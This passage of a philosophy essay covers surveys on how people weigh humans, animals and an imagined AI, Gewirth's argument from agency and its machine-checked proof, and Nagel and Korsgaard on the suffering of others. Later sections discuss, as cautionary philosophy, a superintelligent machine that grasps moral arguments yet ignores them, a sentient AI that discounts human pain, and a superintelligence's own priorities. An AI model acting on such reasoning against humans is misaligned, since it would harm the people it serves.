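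When the human had the higher mental level and the chimpanzee the lower, 86% favoured the human. When both had the higher level, 78% did. When the levels were reversed, 66% still favoured the human and 14% the chimpanzee, although the chimpanzee was much closer to being a person in the psychological sense. In a second study, which included chimpanzees with minds at or above the normal human level, 53% chose the human and 29% the chimpanzee even when the chimpanzee was more capable.

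A richer mind raised a being's priority, but by less than being human did. It also mattered more between chimpanzees than between humans. In the first study, 48% would save the more capable of two chimpanzees, but 32% would save the more capable of two humans, and nearly everyone else thought it equally right to save either. Many people apparently treat humans as equals however much their minds differ, as if being human were the threshold that philosophers have struggled to locate.

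Kumar's idea that we owe individuals the respect appropriate to the normal life of their kind might explain this. Caviola and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling 559 people about either monkeys or imaginary extraterrestrials. The extraterrestrials belonged to a species whose members were normally either as intelligent as humans or much less intelligent. On average, 55% favoured humans over extraterrestrials of the intelligent species and 60% favoured humans over those of the less intelligent one, which is not a significant difference. What is normal for a species therefore seems to matter little to people. But 85% favoured humans over monkeys. If people simply preferred humans to everything else, that figure should have been about the same as the one for the less intelligent extraterrestrials.

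In later studies in the series, participants judged what a non-human rescuer should do. Many thought that members of every species should put their own kind first, much as Bernard Williams thought humans may. Others showed some tendency to treat humans as more valuable in themselves, regardless of the rescuer's species.

A related experiment in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* described human patients in a permanent vegetative state who would never again feel pleasure or pain. Its 203 participants thought it was worse to kill ten such patients to save 100 others (3.10 on the seven-point scale) than to kill ten puppies to save 100 puppies (3.80). Species may explain the difference, but the patients were also once persons, with families and perhaps wishes about how others should treat them.

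None of these experiments settles whether people think *equal suffering* counts for more in a person. The clever chimpanzee would lose more by dying than a less clever one, so a unitarian could also prefer to save it. The study with extraterrestrials included pain relief, but only together with treating illness and saving lives. In a direct test, participants would choose which of two beings in equal pain, only one of them a person, should get a single dose of painkiller. The test would also have to rule out any difference in how much the pain would harm them later.

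### Children and dogs

Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked 249 American children aged six to ten, and 224 adults, whom to save when they could not save both a human and one or more animals. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* gives these results:

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs or one human | 71% saved the dogs | 61% saved the human |
| 100 pigs or one human | 53% saved the pigs | Over 77% saved the human |

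With only one dog against one human, 35% of the children chose the dog. For one pig, 18% chose the pig.

The children rated the intelligence and feelings of humans and animals much as the adults did, so they weren't simply overestimating dogs. Kahane and Caviola suggest that people learn to rank humans so far above animals during adolescence, perhaps to feel more comfortable eating meat. That is possible, but the study included no teenagers and didn't follow the children as they grew up. Adults may also have learned something true, such as how much a human loses by dying young. The results do count against the idea that everyone is born with the adult view.

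### An AI that acts and an AI that feels

Chimpanzees have both feelings and goals, which makes it hard to vary one without the other. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, used an imaginary AI assistant called Corion instead. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read descriptions of Corion that varied its autonomy, its sentience, or both. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals. The sentient one had moods and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came into the room.

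Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, such as whether robots and AIs "deserve to be treated with respect". Averaged over all the measures, sentience had an effect of 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy 0.70. But these averages are high mainly because the descriptions greatly changed how much mind people saw in Corion. The descriptions affected moral consideration much less, and it is less clear which one affected it more.

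The first experiment varied only autonomy, which raised the two measures of moral consideration by 0.44 and 0.33 standard deviations. The second varied only sentience, which raised them by 0.24 (just short of statistical significance) and 0.26. Sentience had the larger effect only in the last two experiments, which varied both. The first two are harder to interpret because people made inferences about the trait they weren't told about. Those who read only that Corion was autonomous also thought it more sentient, and vice versa.

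The last two experiments reduced this problem by telling people whether Corion had each capacity, though reading that it had one still made people think it had slightly more of the other. Compared with people who read that Corion had neither capacity, those who read that it was autonomous but had no feelings still thought AIs deserved better treatment. This suggests that many people have some sympathy with Mogensen's view that Artemis can be wronged though she feels nothing. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, describing Corion as having both capacities did not lead to significantly greater moral consideration than describing it as having only one.

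Describing an AI as autonomous also made it seem more dangerous in all three experiments that varied autonomy, while describing it as sentient did so in only one of the three that varied sentience. So describing an AI as more like a person can make people both more considerate and more afraid of it. Neither description consistently affected support for banning advanced AI.

These questions were about respect, fairness and physical damage, which have more to do with rights than with how much suffering counts. They were also about AIs in general rather than Corion, so the answers may understate what people thought they owed it.

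### From opinions to moral truth

A unitarian can accept all of these findings and still say that most people are wrong. Kahane and Caviola report that, in a study of 257 people, those who favoured humans more strongly also tended to have more racist and sexist attitudes, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41. This fits Singer's comparison of favouring humans to racism and sexism, but it doesn't prove that favouring humans is a prejudice. With correlations of that size, many people who put humans first aren't racist or sexist, and a belief can be true even if people with racist or sexist attitudes are more likely to hold it.

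The findings matter more to philosophers who use common intuitions as evidence. Someone who defends Nozick's formula because it matches common sense now has a weaker case. Most people rank beings roughly as Kagan does, but they seem to do so largely by species, whereas he thinks status depends mainly on mental capacities. If species is morally irrelevant, their agreement supports him less than it appears to.

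Kahane and Caviola think that if people corrected for such biases, they would still rank humans above animals, but by a considerably smaller margin. That conclusion depends on the moral premise that species doesn't matter, which Williams rejected and no survey can establish. Even if we accept that premise, the experiments don't show how large the remaining difference should be, because they measure how strongly people favour humans, not how much of that preference is justified.

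## From one's own rights to the rights of others: the argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that logic could show someone who cares only about himself that he is making a mistake. In his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*, he argued that anyone who acts at all has to claim certain rights for himself, and contradicts himself if he denies the same rights to others.

Gewirth wanted an argument that would work even on someone who doesn't care about morality. Suppose Albert is such a person, and he is burgling Brenda's house. He would still resist if someone tried to lock him in a cellar.

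### The argument step by step

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the agent's own point of view. As Albert would put it, it goes roughly like this:

1. I act for purposes that I consider good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people should not interfere with them.
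5. So I have a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has it.

"Good" in the first step only means worth getting, by the agent's own standards. Albert wouldn't steal Brenda's jewellery if he didn't think it was worth stealing.

*Freedom* is the ability to control one's actions by one's own informed and unforced choice. Violence, deception and addiction can take it away. *Well-being* covers the abilities and resources that an agent needs to succeed, and Gewirth divided it into three levels. The first includes basic needs such as life, health and food. The second includes what keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed or lied to. The third includes what expands those abilities, such as education and self-esteem. A mountaineer and a doctoral student both need freedom and well-being, even though one needs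 rope and the other needs a library.

Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a course handout, lays out a proof by contradiction for a person's claim to a right to freedom and well-being. If Albert denies that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone, then he accepts that they may take these away, and so that it is acceptable for him to be without them. This contradicts his earlier statement that he must have them.

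Gewirth also argued for the sixth step. Suppose Albert says he has the right only because he is clever. Then a stupid Albert would not have it, even though he would still be an agent. But the first five steps apply to every agent, so a stupid Albert would have to claim the right too. Albert therefore has to admit that being an agent is enough to have the right, and that Brenda, who is also an agent, has it too.

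Gewirth called his conclusion the *Principle of Generic Consistency*. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. It also requires them to help people who can't secure their freedom or well-being alone, unless the helper would lose as much by helping.

The principle gives agents rights, but it doesn't settle whether a person's toothache counts for more than a dog's. It also leaves out beings that feel but do not act for reasons, unless some further argument extends rights to them. Mogensen's Artemis, who acts on her own judgments but feels no joy or sorrow, seems to qualify for rights under the principle.

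### What an agent must accept

Gewirth started from judgments that Albert makes simply by acting, and asked what else they commit Albert to. He didn't try to derive Albert's rights from the fact that Albert is an agent, which would be the kind of step from "is" to "ought" that David Hume argued nobody can make. Gewirth called these commitments *dialectically necessary*, meaning that an agent who rejected one would show that they don't understand what it is to be an agent.

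Strictly speaking, the argument concludes that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have rights, not that all agents actually have them. Similarly, perhaps nobody can make a decision without believing that more than one option is open, but this doesn't prove that more than one option ever is.

Gewirth replied that there is no gap between what an agent should do and what reason justifies him in believing he should do. If no agent can consistently reject a principle, no agent could have a better reason to follow it. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know how to act, but it won't satisfy someone asking whether there are moral facts that don't depend on what agents must think.

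Kant made a similar argument in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Each human being necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does the same for the same reason. Kant concluded that we should always treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, as an end and never merely as a means.

Deryck Beyleveld, a British legal and moral philosopher, has defended Gewirth's argument since the 1980s. In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, he points out that Kant's and Gewirth's arguments both have two stages. The first concerns what an agent has to accept about himself, and the second extends it to everyone. But Kant starts from the value that a rational being places on its own existence, and Gewirth from what an agent needs to get anything done. Beyleveld thinks this difference affects the results. On his interpretation, agents can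 waive the rights that Gewirth gives them, as a boxer does when she lets her opponent hit her, whereas Kant also believed in strict duties to oneself, which nobody can waive.

### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

A chess player who wants to win must keep her king safe, but she doesn't have to think her opponent ought not to attack it. This "must" applies only to her. When Albert says that he must have freedom, he seems to mean only that he can't achieve his purposes without it. He can consistently say this and accept that Brenda may lock him in the cellar, so the proof by contradiction fails unless "must" already means more than this.

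A defender of Gewirth can answer that the chess player could stop playing, whereas Albert can't choose anything without being an agent. Albert therefore can't escape his need, but it is still only his.

Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to humans, made a similar objection to an argument that he modelled on Gewirth's. As Beyleveld reports, Williams accepted the last step, which is that if being an agent is enough to give Albert a right, it is enough to give Brenda one. But he didn't think Albert had to claim a right. Albert's wants give him a reason to resist interference, but they don't necessarily give anyone else a reason to do anything. Albert could also refuse to talk about rights at all, and fight to stay out of the cellar without saying whether Brenda may put him there.

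Williams added that Albert wants freedom only because of the other things he wants. If wanting freedom gave him a right to it, he would have just as good a claim to those other things, including the jewellery. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) argues that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent in general, and so claims only what agents in general need. That might explain why Albert would claim a right to freedom but not to the jewellery. But it isn't obvious why he couldn't see himself this way and still claim no rights.

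Beyleveld agrees that Williams refuted the argument he attributed to Gewirth, but denies that Gewirth made that argument. In Beyleveld's version, Albert relies on more than his wanting freedom. Anyone who pursues a goal has to accept that he ought to take the necessary means or give the goal up, because otherwise he doesn't understand what acting is. Since freedom and well-being are means to every goal, Albert has to accept that he ought to defend them. This gives the "ought" a stronger basis, but it still applies only to Albert.

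Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, offers another argument for the step from one's own rights to the rights of others. Suppose Albert were completely impartial and treated Brenda's need for freedom and well-being exactly as he treats his own. He would then have to grant her a right to them. But he has only taken the same attitude towards her need that he must take towards his own. So, Beyleveld argues, Albert's attitude towards his own need must already amount to claiming a right. Beyleveld thinks this surely refutes all scepticism about the step.

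However, the right could come from the impartiality rather than from a claim the agent had already made for herself. Similarly, a trustee who is careful with her own money and promises to treat a client's money as if it were her own has a duty to be careful with the client's. That duty comes from her promise, and it doesn't show that she already thought other people had a duty to look after her money.

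Beyleveld's argument does work for people who already believe in equality. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, and someone who sincerely grants a person a right to do something should also grant her the means to do it. Since everyone needs freedom and well-being to exercise any right at all, anyone who accepts the Declaration has a strong reason to accept that everyone has rights to both. The argument doesn't apply to Albert, who has never accepted the Declaration.

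### From my right to yours

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth says that the agent's rights are at first only *prudential*, meaning that the agent claims them to protect his own interests. They become moral when he admits that all other agents have the same rights.

Critics object that this admission can mean two things. Albert may have to admit that Brenda must claim a right for the same reason he does, but that is different from admitting that he must respect her claim. Every runner in a race has a reason to try to win because she is in the race. Each runner can accept that the others have the same reason without having to help them win.

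The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected, in a passage that Beyleveld quotes, that consistency can force me to acknowledge that your desires are reasons for *you*, just as mine are for me, but it can't force me to share your reasons. She added that even if it could, I would owe it to myself, not to you, to treat you well.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams distinguishes reasoning about what to do from reasoning about what to believe. If two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe, at least one of them is wrong, so each must aim for conclusions consistent with whatever the other correctly believes. But two people can each reason flawlessly about what to do and still end up fighting over the same jewellery. Williams concluded that "there is no route to the impartial standpoint from rational deliberation alone."

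Beyleveld replies that most reasons can stay private. If Brenda collects stamps, Albert doesn't have to care about stamps. But Albert can't give up his commitment to freedom and well-being, and he has it because he is an agent, not because he is Albert. Agency is the same in Brenda, so Beyleveld thinks the commitment must cover her freedom and well-being as well as his own. Beyleveld also denies that Albert would owe this duty only to himself, since Brenda is the one who can release him from it.

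This doesn't fully answer the example of the race, because being a runner is also the same in every runner. The two weak steps in Gewirth's argument are also harder to defend together than separately. If "I have a right" means only that Albert needs certain things from others for his own purposes, he can easily accept it, but Brenda's right then means only that she needs certain things from him. If it means that other people have a reason to leave him alone, Brenda's right binds him, but his need isn't enough to establish his own. The argument requires one meaning that works in both steps, and I don't think Beyleveld has found it.

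Korsgaard tried to avoid the problem by arguing that reasons are public by nature. Suppose a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks he would see that he would resent it, not merely dislike it, which means he would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop. If he thinks people have this obligation to him just because he is human, others can claim the same obligation from him. Beyleveld points out that Gewirth also makes this last inference. It works against most burglars, who resent being robbed, but not against a burglar who dislikes being robbed without resenting it.

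An agent that claims a moral right *because it is an agent* must grant the right to other agents, and even Williams accepts this. But if an agent doesn't have to claim a right at all, it can also choose a narrower basis for the claim. A man who says he has rights because he is human could deny them to an intelligent robot without contradicting himself. He might still be wrong, and he would need another argument to show that being human matters.

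### A proof that a computer can check

The critic Kai Nielsen said in 1984 that Gewirth's thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller checked Gewirth's reasoning with Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. They first published their proof in 2018, and the current version is *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2026).

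Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used an idea from the philosopher David Kaplan to represent what an agent must accept. Kaplan pointed out that "I am here now" is true whenever anybody says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. They looked for statements about rights that are true in a similar way from every agent's standpoint.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) derives two theorems. The weaker one is that "I have a right to my freedom and well-being" holds from every agent's standpoint. The stronger one is that "every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being" also holds from every agent's standpoint. The paper reports that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

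Gewirth's own premises weren't enough, so they added some, including these four:

- If something is possible, and it is true by definition that it is good for an agent, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone is interfering with a thing if, and only if, it can't actually come about.
- Whatever is an agent is essentially an agent. This implies that an individual who is an agent from its own standpoint is also one from everybody else's.

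*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which describes the wider method, says that the software helped reveal and fix some minor issues in Gewirth's argument. The first addition is not minor, though, because it assumes what Williams denied. It infers what ought to be so from what is good for one agent, and the "ought" in the formula doesn't belong to any particular agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say it is the weakest premise they could find that makes the proof work. The premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if a landslide has made it impossible for a climber to survive, somebody is interfering with her.

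The software also found a model in which all the premises hold, with one individual and two possible worlds, which shows that the premises are consistent. But consistent premises can still be false. For example, "All fish can sing, and trout are fish, so trout can sing" is a valid argument from consistent premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not trying to defend Gewirth. Their proof helps both sides, because anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to reject a particular premise or definition, or the logic itself.

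### Would the argument bind a machine?

The computer scientist András Kornai had asked for a proof like this several years earlier. In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), he sought a guarantee that machines with at least human-level intelligence would not destroy humanity. He looked for limits that hold regardless of a machine's intelligence or goals. For example, no machine can square the circle with a ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai thought that if Gewirth's argument were a theorem, it would bind every machine capable of understanding it. He expected it only to stop machines from doing serious harm, not to give them human values.

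An important flaw in the comparison with geometry is that squaring the circle is impossible, whereas a machine that tries to lock everyone in a cellar might succeed and would, at worst, be inconsistent. *Against Coercion* (2026) expresses a related hope that humans and machines might come to agree on morality because both can discover objective moral truths, if there are any. It also notes that agents can break moral laws but not physical ones.

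Kornai saw this difficulty. He called the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and pointed out that people live with contradictions all the time, as when they say "I know I shouldn't, but" and take another slice of cheesecake. As a solution, he proposed that machines that respect Gewirth's principle would be fitter than those that don't, and would restrain them. To guarantee this, he wanted a further theorem showing that a system of reasoning could outdo one that proves the principle only if it also proved the principle. He admitted that this part was speculative.

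For the principle to protect humans, a machine that accepted it would also have to recognise them as agents. Kornai notes that people have often denied others their rights by calling them subhuman, and that few people hesitate to poison termites. The formal proof assumes that agents count as agents from every standpoint, so it doesn't solve this problem. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld concedes that no agent can be certain that anyone else is one. He and Shaun Pattinson have argued that, as a precaution, agents should grant rights to whatever appears to be an agent.

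Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, return to the proposal after the formalisation. They argue that values people impose on a machine may fade as it develops, whereas its rationality can only increase, so safety should depend on its rationality. But they don't assume that reasoning would override a machine's drives, because they take seriously Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. Nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, for example, because a more primitive part of the brain takes over. They want to experiment with ways of combining logical reasoning with learned drives, in a closed environment where a system can do nothing except prove theorems.

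### Understanding the argument and ignoring it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version and names Kornai's proposal among the views he opposes. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals effectively in many different situations.

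Armstrong notes that brilliant scientists have ranged from humanitarian to vindictive, and that some have done evil things. Some designs for artificial agents also keep the goal separate from the part that makes plans, so a designer could replace the goal without changing the planning. And the claim that no intelligent agent could have a certain goal is very strong, because it implies that a whole society trying for a million years to build such an agent would have to fail. Armstrong makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and for goals too complicated for the agent to use.

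If he is right, a machine could read Gewirth, find no mistake, and behave as before. It might use the argument to predict how people who care about consistency will behave. Kornai could say that such a machine isn't fully rational, because it accepts that it ought to respect others but doesn't. That may be a fair use of "rational", but this failing wouldn't make the machine any worse at engineering or strategy. The machine could also avoid the contradiction by having no beliefs about what anyone ought to do, as Williams thought Albert could.

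Gewirth and Armstrong could both be right. Beyleveld explains that an agent ought to act on a dialectically necessary commitment, but may fail to and still be an agent. Armstrong's thesis is about which agents could exist, not what they ought to do. Kornai's guarantee also requires highly intelligent agents to *act* on whatever they are logically committed to. A designer could build a machine that checks its plans against Gewirth's principle, but people would then be relying on the designer to give it the right goal. Kornai wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever the machine's goals were.

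## From one's own suffering to the suffering of others

Gewirth's argument covers only beings that act for purposes, so even if it worked, it might not apply to newborn babies. Another line of argument starts from pain, which babies and dogs also feel. Anyone who has burned a hand knows that pain is bad, and several philosophers have argued that this knowledge already gives a person some reason to care about the pain of other people and animals.

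### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), first published in 1874, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared the good of a whole life, made up of many moments, with the good of the whole world, made up of many individuals. A toothache next month will be as bad as the same toothache today, so it is unreasonable to care less about it just because it comes later. Likewise, Sidgwick thought it self-evident that no individual's good matters more than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

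Sidgwick added that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at one part of it. It follows that each of us should care about another individual's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or "less certainly knowable or attainable". He included animals, because he thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He admitted that it is even harder to compare an animal's pleasures with a human's than to compare two humans', but this is a problem for anyone who gives animals' pain any weight.

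Albert, the burglar who cares only about himself, can avoid this argument by claiming only that his happiness is the ultimate goal *for him*. Sidgwick conceded that nobody can prove him wrong, because the difference between one individual and another is real and fundamental. But if Albert claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, Sidgwick can ask why Brenda's equal happiness is any less important.

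Albert goes to the dentist now to avoid a worse toothache later. But Sidgwick argued that if Albert can ask why he should give up his own happiness for Brenda's, he can also ask why he should give up a present pleasure for a future one. David Hume thought that a self is only a series of connected experiences. If so, it isn't obvious why Albert should care more about the later experiences in his own series than about those in Brenda's.

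In *Nothing matters in survival*, Rachels and Alter (2005) go further, arguing that nothing about continuing to exist justifies special concern for oneself. Their argument doesn't depend on any theory of what a person is. Albert could agree and care only about what he feels right now, but then he would have no reason to plan his next burglary.

Sidgwick never gave up the egoist's principle. He thought it reasonable to promote everyone's good, but also to put one's own happiness first. The two principles usually lead to the same actions, but sometimes duty requires a person to risk their life for strangers, and Sidgwick didn't think the pleasures of sympathy could always make up for that. Unless something like a God rewards people for doing their duty, he thought, reason is "divided against itself" in such cases, and people have to act on other impulses.

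### The man in the next bed

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a patient in hospital with severe burns after a fire. The patient understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the pain of the burned patient next to him gives that neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel thinks this question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own, and that gives the patient a reason to want it relieved.

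A reason is *agent-relative* if it is a reason only for a particular person, such as a mother's special reason to go to her son's school play. It is *agent-neutral* if it is a reason for anyone. Nagel thinks that pain gives people both kinds of reason. In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) argues that the thought "this is mine" plays no part in making a pain seem bad to the person who has it. When he considers his pain from the outside, he judges that "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

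He also points out that the alternative is strange. If a headache is bad only for the person who has it, she has a reason to take an aspirin, but from an impartial standpoint there is no reason for her to have one. Everyone with a headache would be trying to get rid of something that, from that standpoint, doesn't matter at all.

Nagel doesn't extend this argument to everything people want. A woman's wish to run a marathon may give strangers no reason to care whether she finishes, because the marathon is her own project. But a person doesn't have to decide to want a burn to stop hurting. Neither does a dog, so the argument applies to animals more easily than one based on plans would. Nagel makes this extension himself in *Mind and Cosmos*, where he argues that we can see, by generalising from our own suffering, that making another creature suffer counts against an act.

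Nagel accuses the egoist only of being unreasonable, whereas Gewirth accuses him of contradicting himself. Nagel's weaker charge may be wise. In *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, Tilley (2023) believes that for many years the consensus was that every attempt in the 1960s and 1970s to show egoism inconsistent had failed. He isn't convinced, because he isn't satisfied with any of the replies to the most challenging attempt, which Richmond Campbell published in 1972.

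Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel moves too quickly from "equally awful" to "bad for everyone". For example, two people can have equally large debts, yet each has a reason to pay only their own. To rule out that pain is like this, Nagel would have to show that its awfulness is agent-neutral.

Nagel can answer that a debt is always somebody's debt, whereas a pain seems bad even to someone who isn't thinking about whose it is. But not thinking about whose pain it is doesn't show that it makes no difference. Stuart Rachels (2002) examined several arguments of this kind and thought that all but one fail completely. In the remaining argument, he attends to his pain and seems to find a reason to end it that has nothing to do with its being his. He thinks this provides some grounds for rejecting egoism. An egoist could reply that Rachels has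 only attended to his own pains, so he has had no chance to find out whether it matters that they are his.

*Decline of egoism* defends the simpler objection that people have good reasons to act besides their own interests. If someone asks why you pulled a child off a railway line, it is enough to say that a train was coming. You don't have to add that saving her made you happy. This won't persuade Albert, but most people have no reason to start from his view of what counts as a reason.

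### Valuing oneself as an animal

Korsgaard rejects the idea of a value that belongs to no one's point of view. In an earlier paper on Nagel, she argued that values depend on relations between people. In her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures*, she tries to show, without relying on the point of view of the universe, that humans have obligations to animals.

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, describes value as "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. A woman's broken leg is bad for her, and a dog's is bad for the dog. Korsgaard thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them is more important, because there is no point of view from which to rank them.

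Her argument goes roughly like this, using her example of someone who wants to grow vegetables:

1. When I decide to plant a garden, I treat it as worth having from everyone's point of view. I expect other people not to trample on it without a good reason.
2. My only basis for this is that the garden is good for me.
3. So I am treating myself as an *end in itself*, a being whose good matters absolutely, just because things can be good or bad for me.
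4. Things can be good or bad for animals too.
5. So I have to treat animals as ends in themselves.

According to Sebo's *Review of Fellow Creatures* (2019), Korsgaard claims that if you value anything at all, you must value all sentient beings as ends.

Kant thought that only rational beings were ends in themselves. Korsgaard, who adapts his ideas, replies that this status has an active side and a passive side. On the active side, people make moral laws for themselves and each other, which a dog can't do. On the passive side, they are creatures whose good is worth pursuing, and a dog can be one too. She concludes that we shouldn't eat animals or experiment on them.

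She also denies that we can add up what is good for different creatures. This would stop a hundred million shrimp from outweighing a thousand people, but it makes it harder to explain why someone with enough painkiller to treat either five burned patients or one should help the five.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, rejects the first step. Other people may see that a garden makes sense for anyone in my position, but this gives them no reason to want me to have one. He imagines running off with your badly guarded possessions while you have your eye on his. Each can see that the other is acting sensibly, but neither has to help. The runners in a race posed much the same problem for Gewirth.

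Godfrey-Smith also considers a stronger version of the argument, from a 2011 paper by Korsgaard. She argued there that when I value myself, I value my "animal self", the self for whom things can be naturally good or bad. Animals have such selves too, so valuing mine would commit me to valuing theirs. He doubts that ordinary choices involve anything like this, and it is hard to believe that someone who buys a sandwich is thereby valuing animal nature.

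Andrew Chignell's review of *Fellow Creatures* (2020) concentrates on the step from humans to animals. Perhaps I treat my garden as worth having because it is good for *me*, not just because it is good for some creature or other. Generalising from that shows only that each animal should treat its own good this way, which animals can't do. Alternatively, humans may have their special standing because they can treat their own good as something that others should respect, which would bring us back to Kant's view.

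The second alternative seems to exclude babies, who don't have this ability either. Korsgaard can't easily use this reply, because she thinks a baby is a human at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being. But someone who doesn't share that view can use it.

Chignell's first alternative resembles the egoist's reply to Nagel, since on both views it matters whose good it is. This is easier to believe about a good such as a garden than about relief from the pain of a burn. The 2011 paper also discusses a more modest argument based on the special status of a few natural goods, such as avoiding pain. That argument seems more promising to me, though it would still need an answer to Carlson.

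### Knowing who is in pain

Someone may accept that all pain matters equally and still boil a crab alive because he doubts that crabs feel anything. Sidgwick's principle allows for this, since it lets us give less weight to a good that is less certainly knowable.

A review of *Fellow Creatures* in The Philosophers' Magazine quotes Korsgaard's view that empathy lets humans grasp that other creatures are "important to themselves". But people find it much easier to empathise with a whimpering puppy than with a crab.

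John Stuart Mill explained in 1865 how we can know about other minds. I know from my own case that an injury to my body causes pain, and that pain makes me cry out. When I see other people, with bodies like mine, are injured and cry out, I infer that they felt pain in between. Philosophers call this the *argument from analogy*.

The usual objection to inferring other people's pain from one's own is that it generalises from one example. A traveller who finds a trumpet in his suitcase shouldn't conclude that every suitcase in the airport contains one. Many philosophers argue instead that pain best explains how other people behave. Similarity still matters on this account, because if a burned stranger has nerves like mine and screams as I would, the same explanation probably applies to both of us.

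People who reason from similarity are most confident about minds like their own, and often they should be. If a dog has similar nerves to ours, guards an injured leg and calms down after a painkiller, that is evidence that it was in pain. But some similarities have little to do with feeling. A fish on a hook can't scream or grimace, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Neither fact is good evidence that the animal feels nothing. Similarity can also mislead us in the other direction, since a language model trained on human writing can produce the words "that hurts" whether or not anything hurts it.

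Giving equal weight to equal pain wouldn't remove this bias. Suppose a cook is 99% sure that a burned human feels pain and 20% sure that a burned crab does, and that each would feel 10 units of pain if it could feel any. If he multiplies each amount by its probability, the human's pain counts as 9.9 units and the crab's as 2. He will help the human first unless the crab's pain would be more than 49.5 units. This may be fair if the 20% came from careful research, but if he based it on the crab's lack of a face, he is discriminating against crabs even though he weighs equal pain equally.

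### An unfamiliar mind looking at humans

Suppose that a sentient machine reasons about us in the same way. It knows from its own case that feelings accompany certain computations in silicon, so it is almost certain that its copies can suffer. When it examines humans, it finds wet cells that send signals slowly, and it can't match their activity to anything in itself. If it is 99% sure that its copies can suffer and 20% sure that we can, it will relieve a copy's pain of 10 units before a human's pain of 49, even if it sincerely accepts Sidgwick's axiom.

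We could tell the machine that we suffer. But if it learned to talk from human writing, it may know that a system can talk about pain without feeling any. Our best answer, which a crab couldn't give, might be that humans talked about pain long before they had anyone to imitate, so something else must explain why they started. We might also ask the machine to be cautious and give us some consideration even if it thought there was only a small chance that we could feel, though most people don't do that for crabs.

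A machine with no feelings of its own would have a different difficulty. Nagel asks people to generalise from pains they have felt, and Korsgaard from what is good or bad for them. Mogensen's Artemis, for instance, has no pain to generalise from. She might still learn from others that pain is bad, much as a person born unable to feel physical pain can learn not to hurt people, but she would be relying on their testimony.

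### Treating the weak as one hopes the strong will treat oneself

Jean-Paul Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks how a sentient artificial superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, might regard us. The paper assumes that such a system would have moral beliefs and act on them, although Gewirth's argument showed how large the gap between accepting a principle and acting on it can be. Van Belle proposes eight principles that the system might hold or that might describe its morality:

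| Principle | What it would mean | Van Belle's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | It treats weaker minds as it hopes stronger ones will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | More conscious beings are kinder and fairer | Low |
| Moral acuity | It draws finer distinctions, for example between individual humans and humanity as a whole | High |
| Increasing variety | Such systems differ from one another morally more than humans do, for better and worse | High |
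| Insurance | It preserves other species in case they have qualities it can't replace | High |
| Precaution | It protects beings that may be sentient | High |
| Family preference | It gives special treatment to its creators or offspring | Low |
| Gradualism | It puts its own needs above those of less sentient beings | High |

These principles are conjectures. Van Belle states that no empirical evidence supports them and that the confidence levels are subjective, so "high" means only that Van Belle finds a principle plausible.

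The name of the first principle combines "recursive" and "reciprocity". The system might expect an even more powerful successor, and treat humans well in the hope that the successor will treat it well. But its kindness to humans wouldn't make the successor kind unless the successor learned from its example or cared about its record. If the system were designing the successor, it could instead try to build one that would be kind to its maker. And a system that expected to remain the most powerful mind forever would not have this reason to treat humans well.

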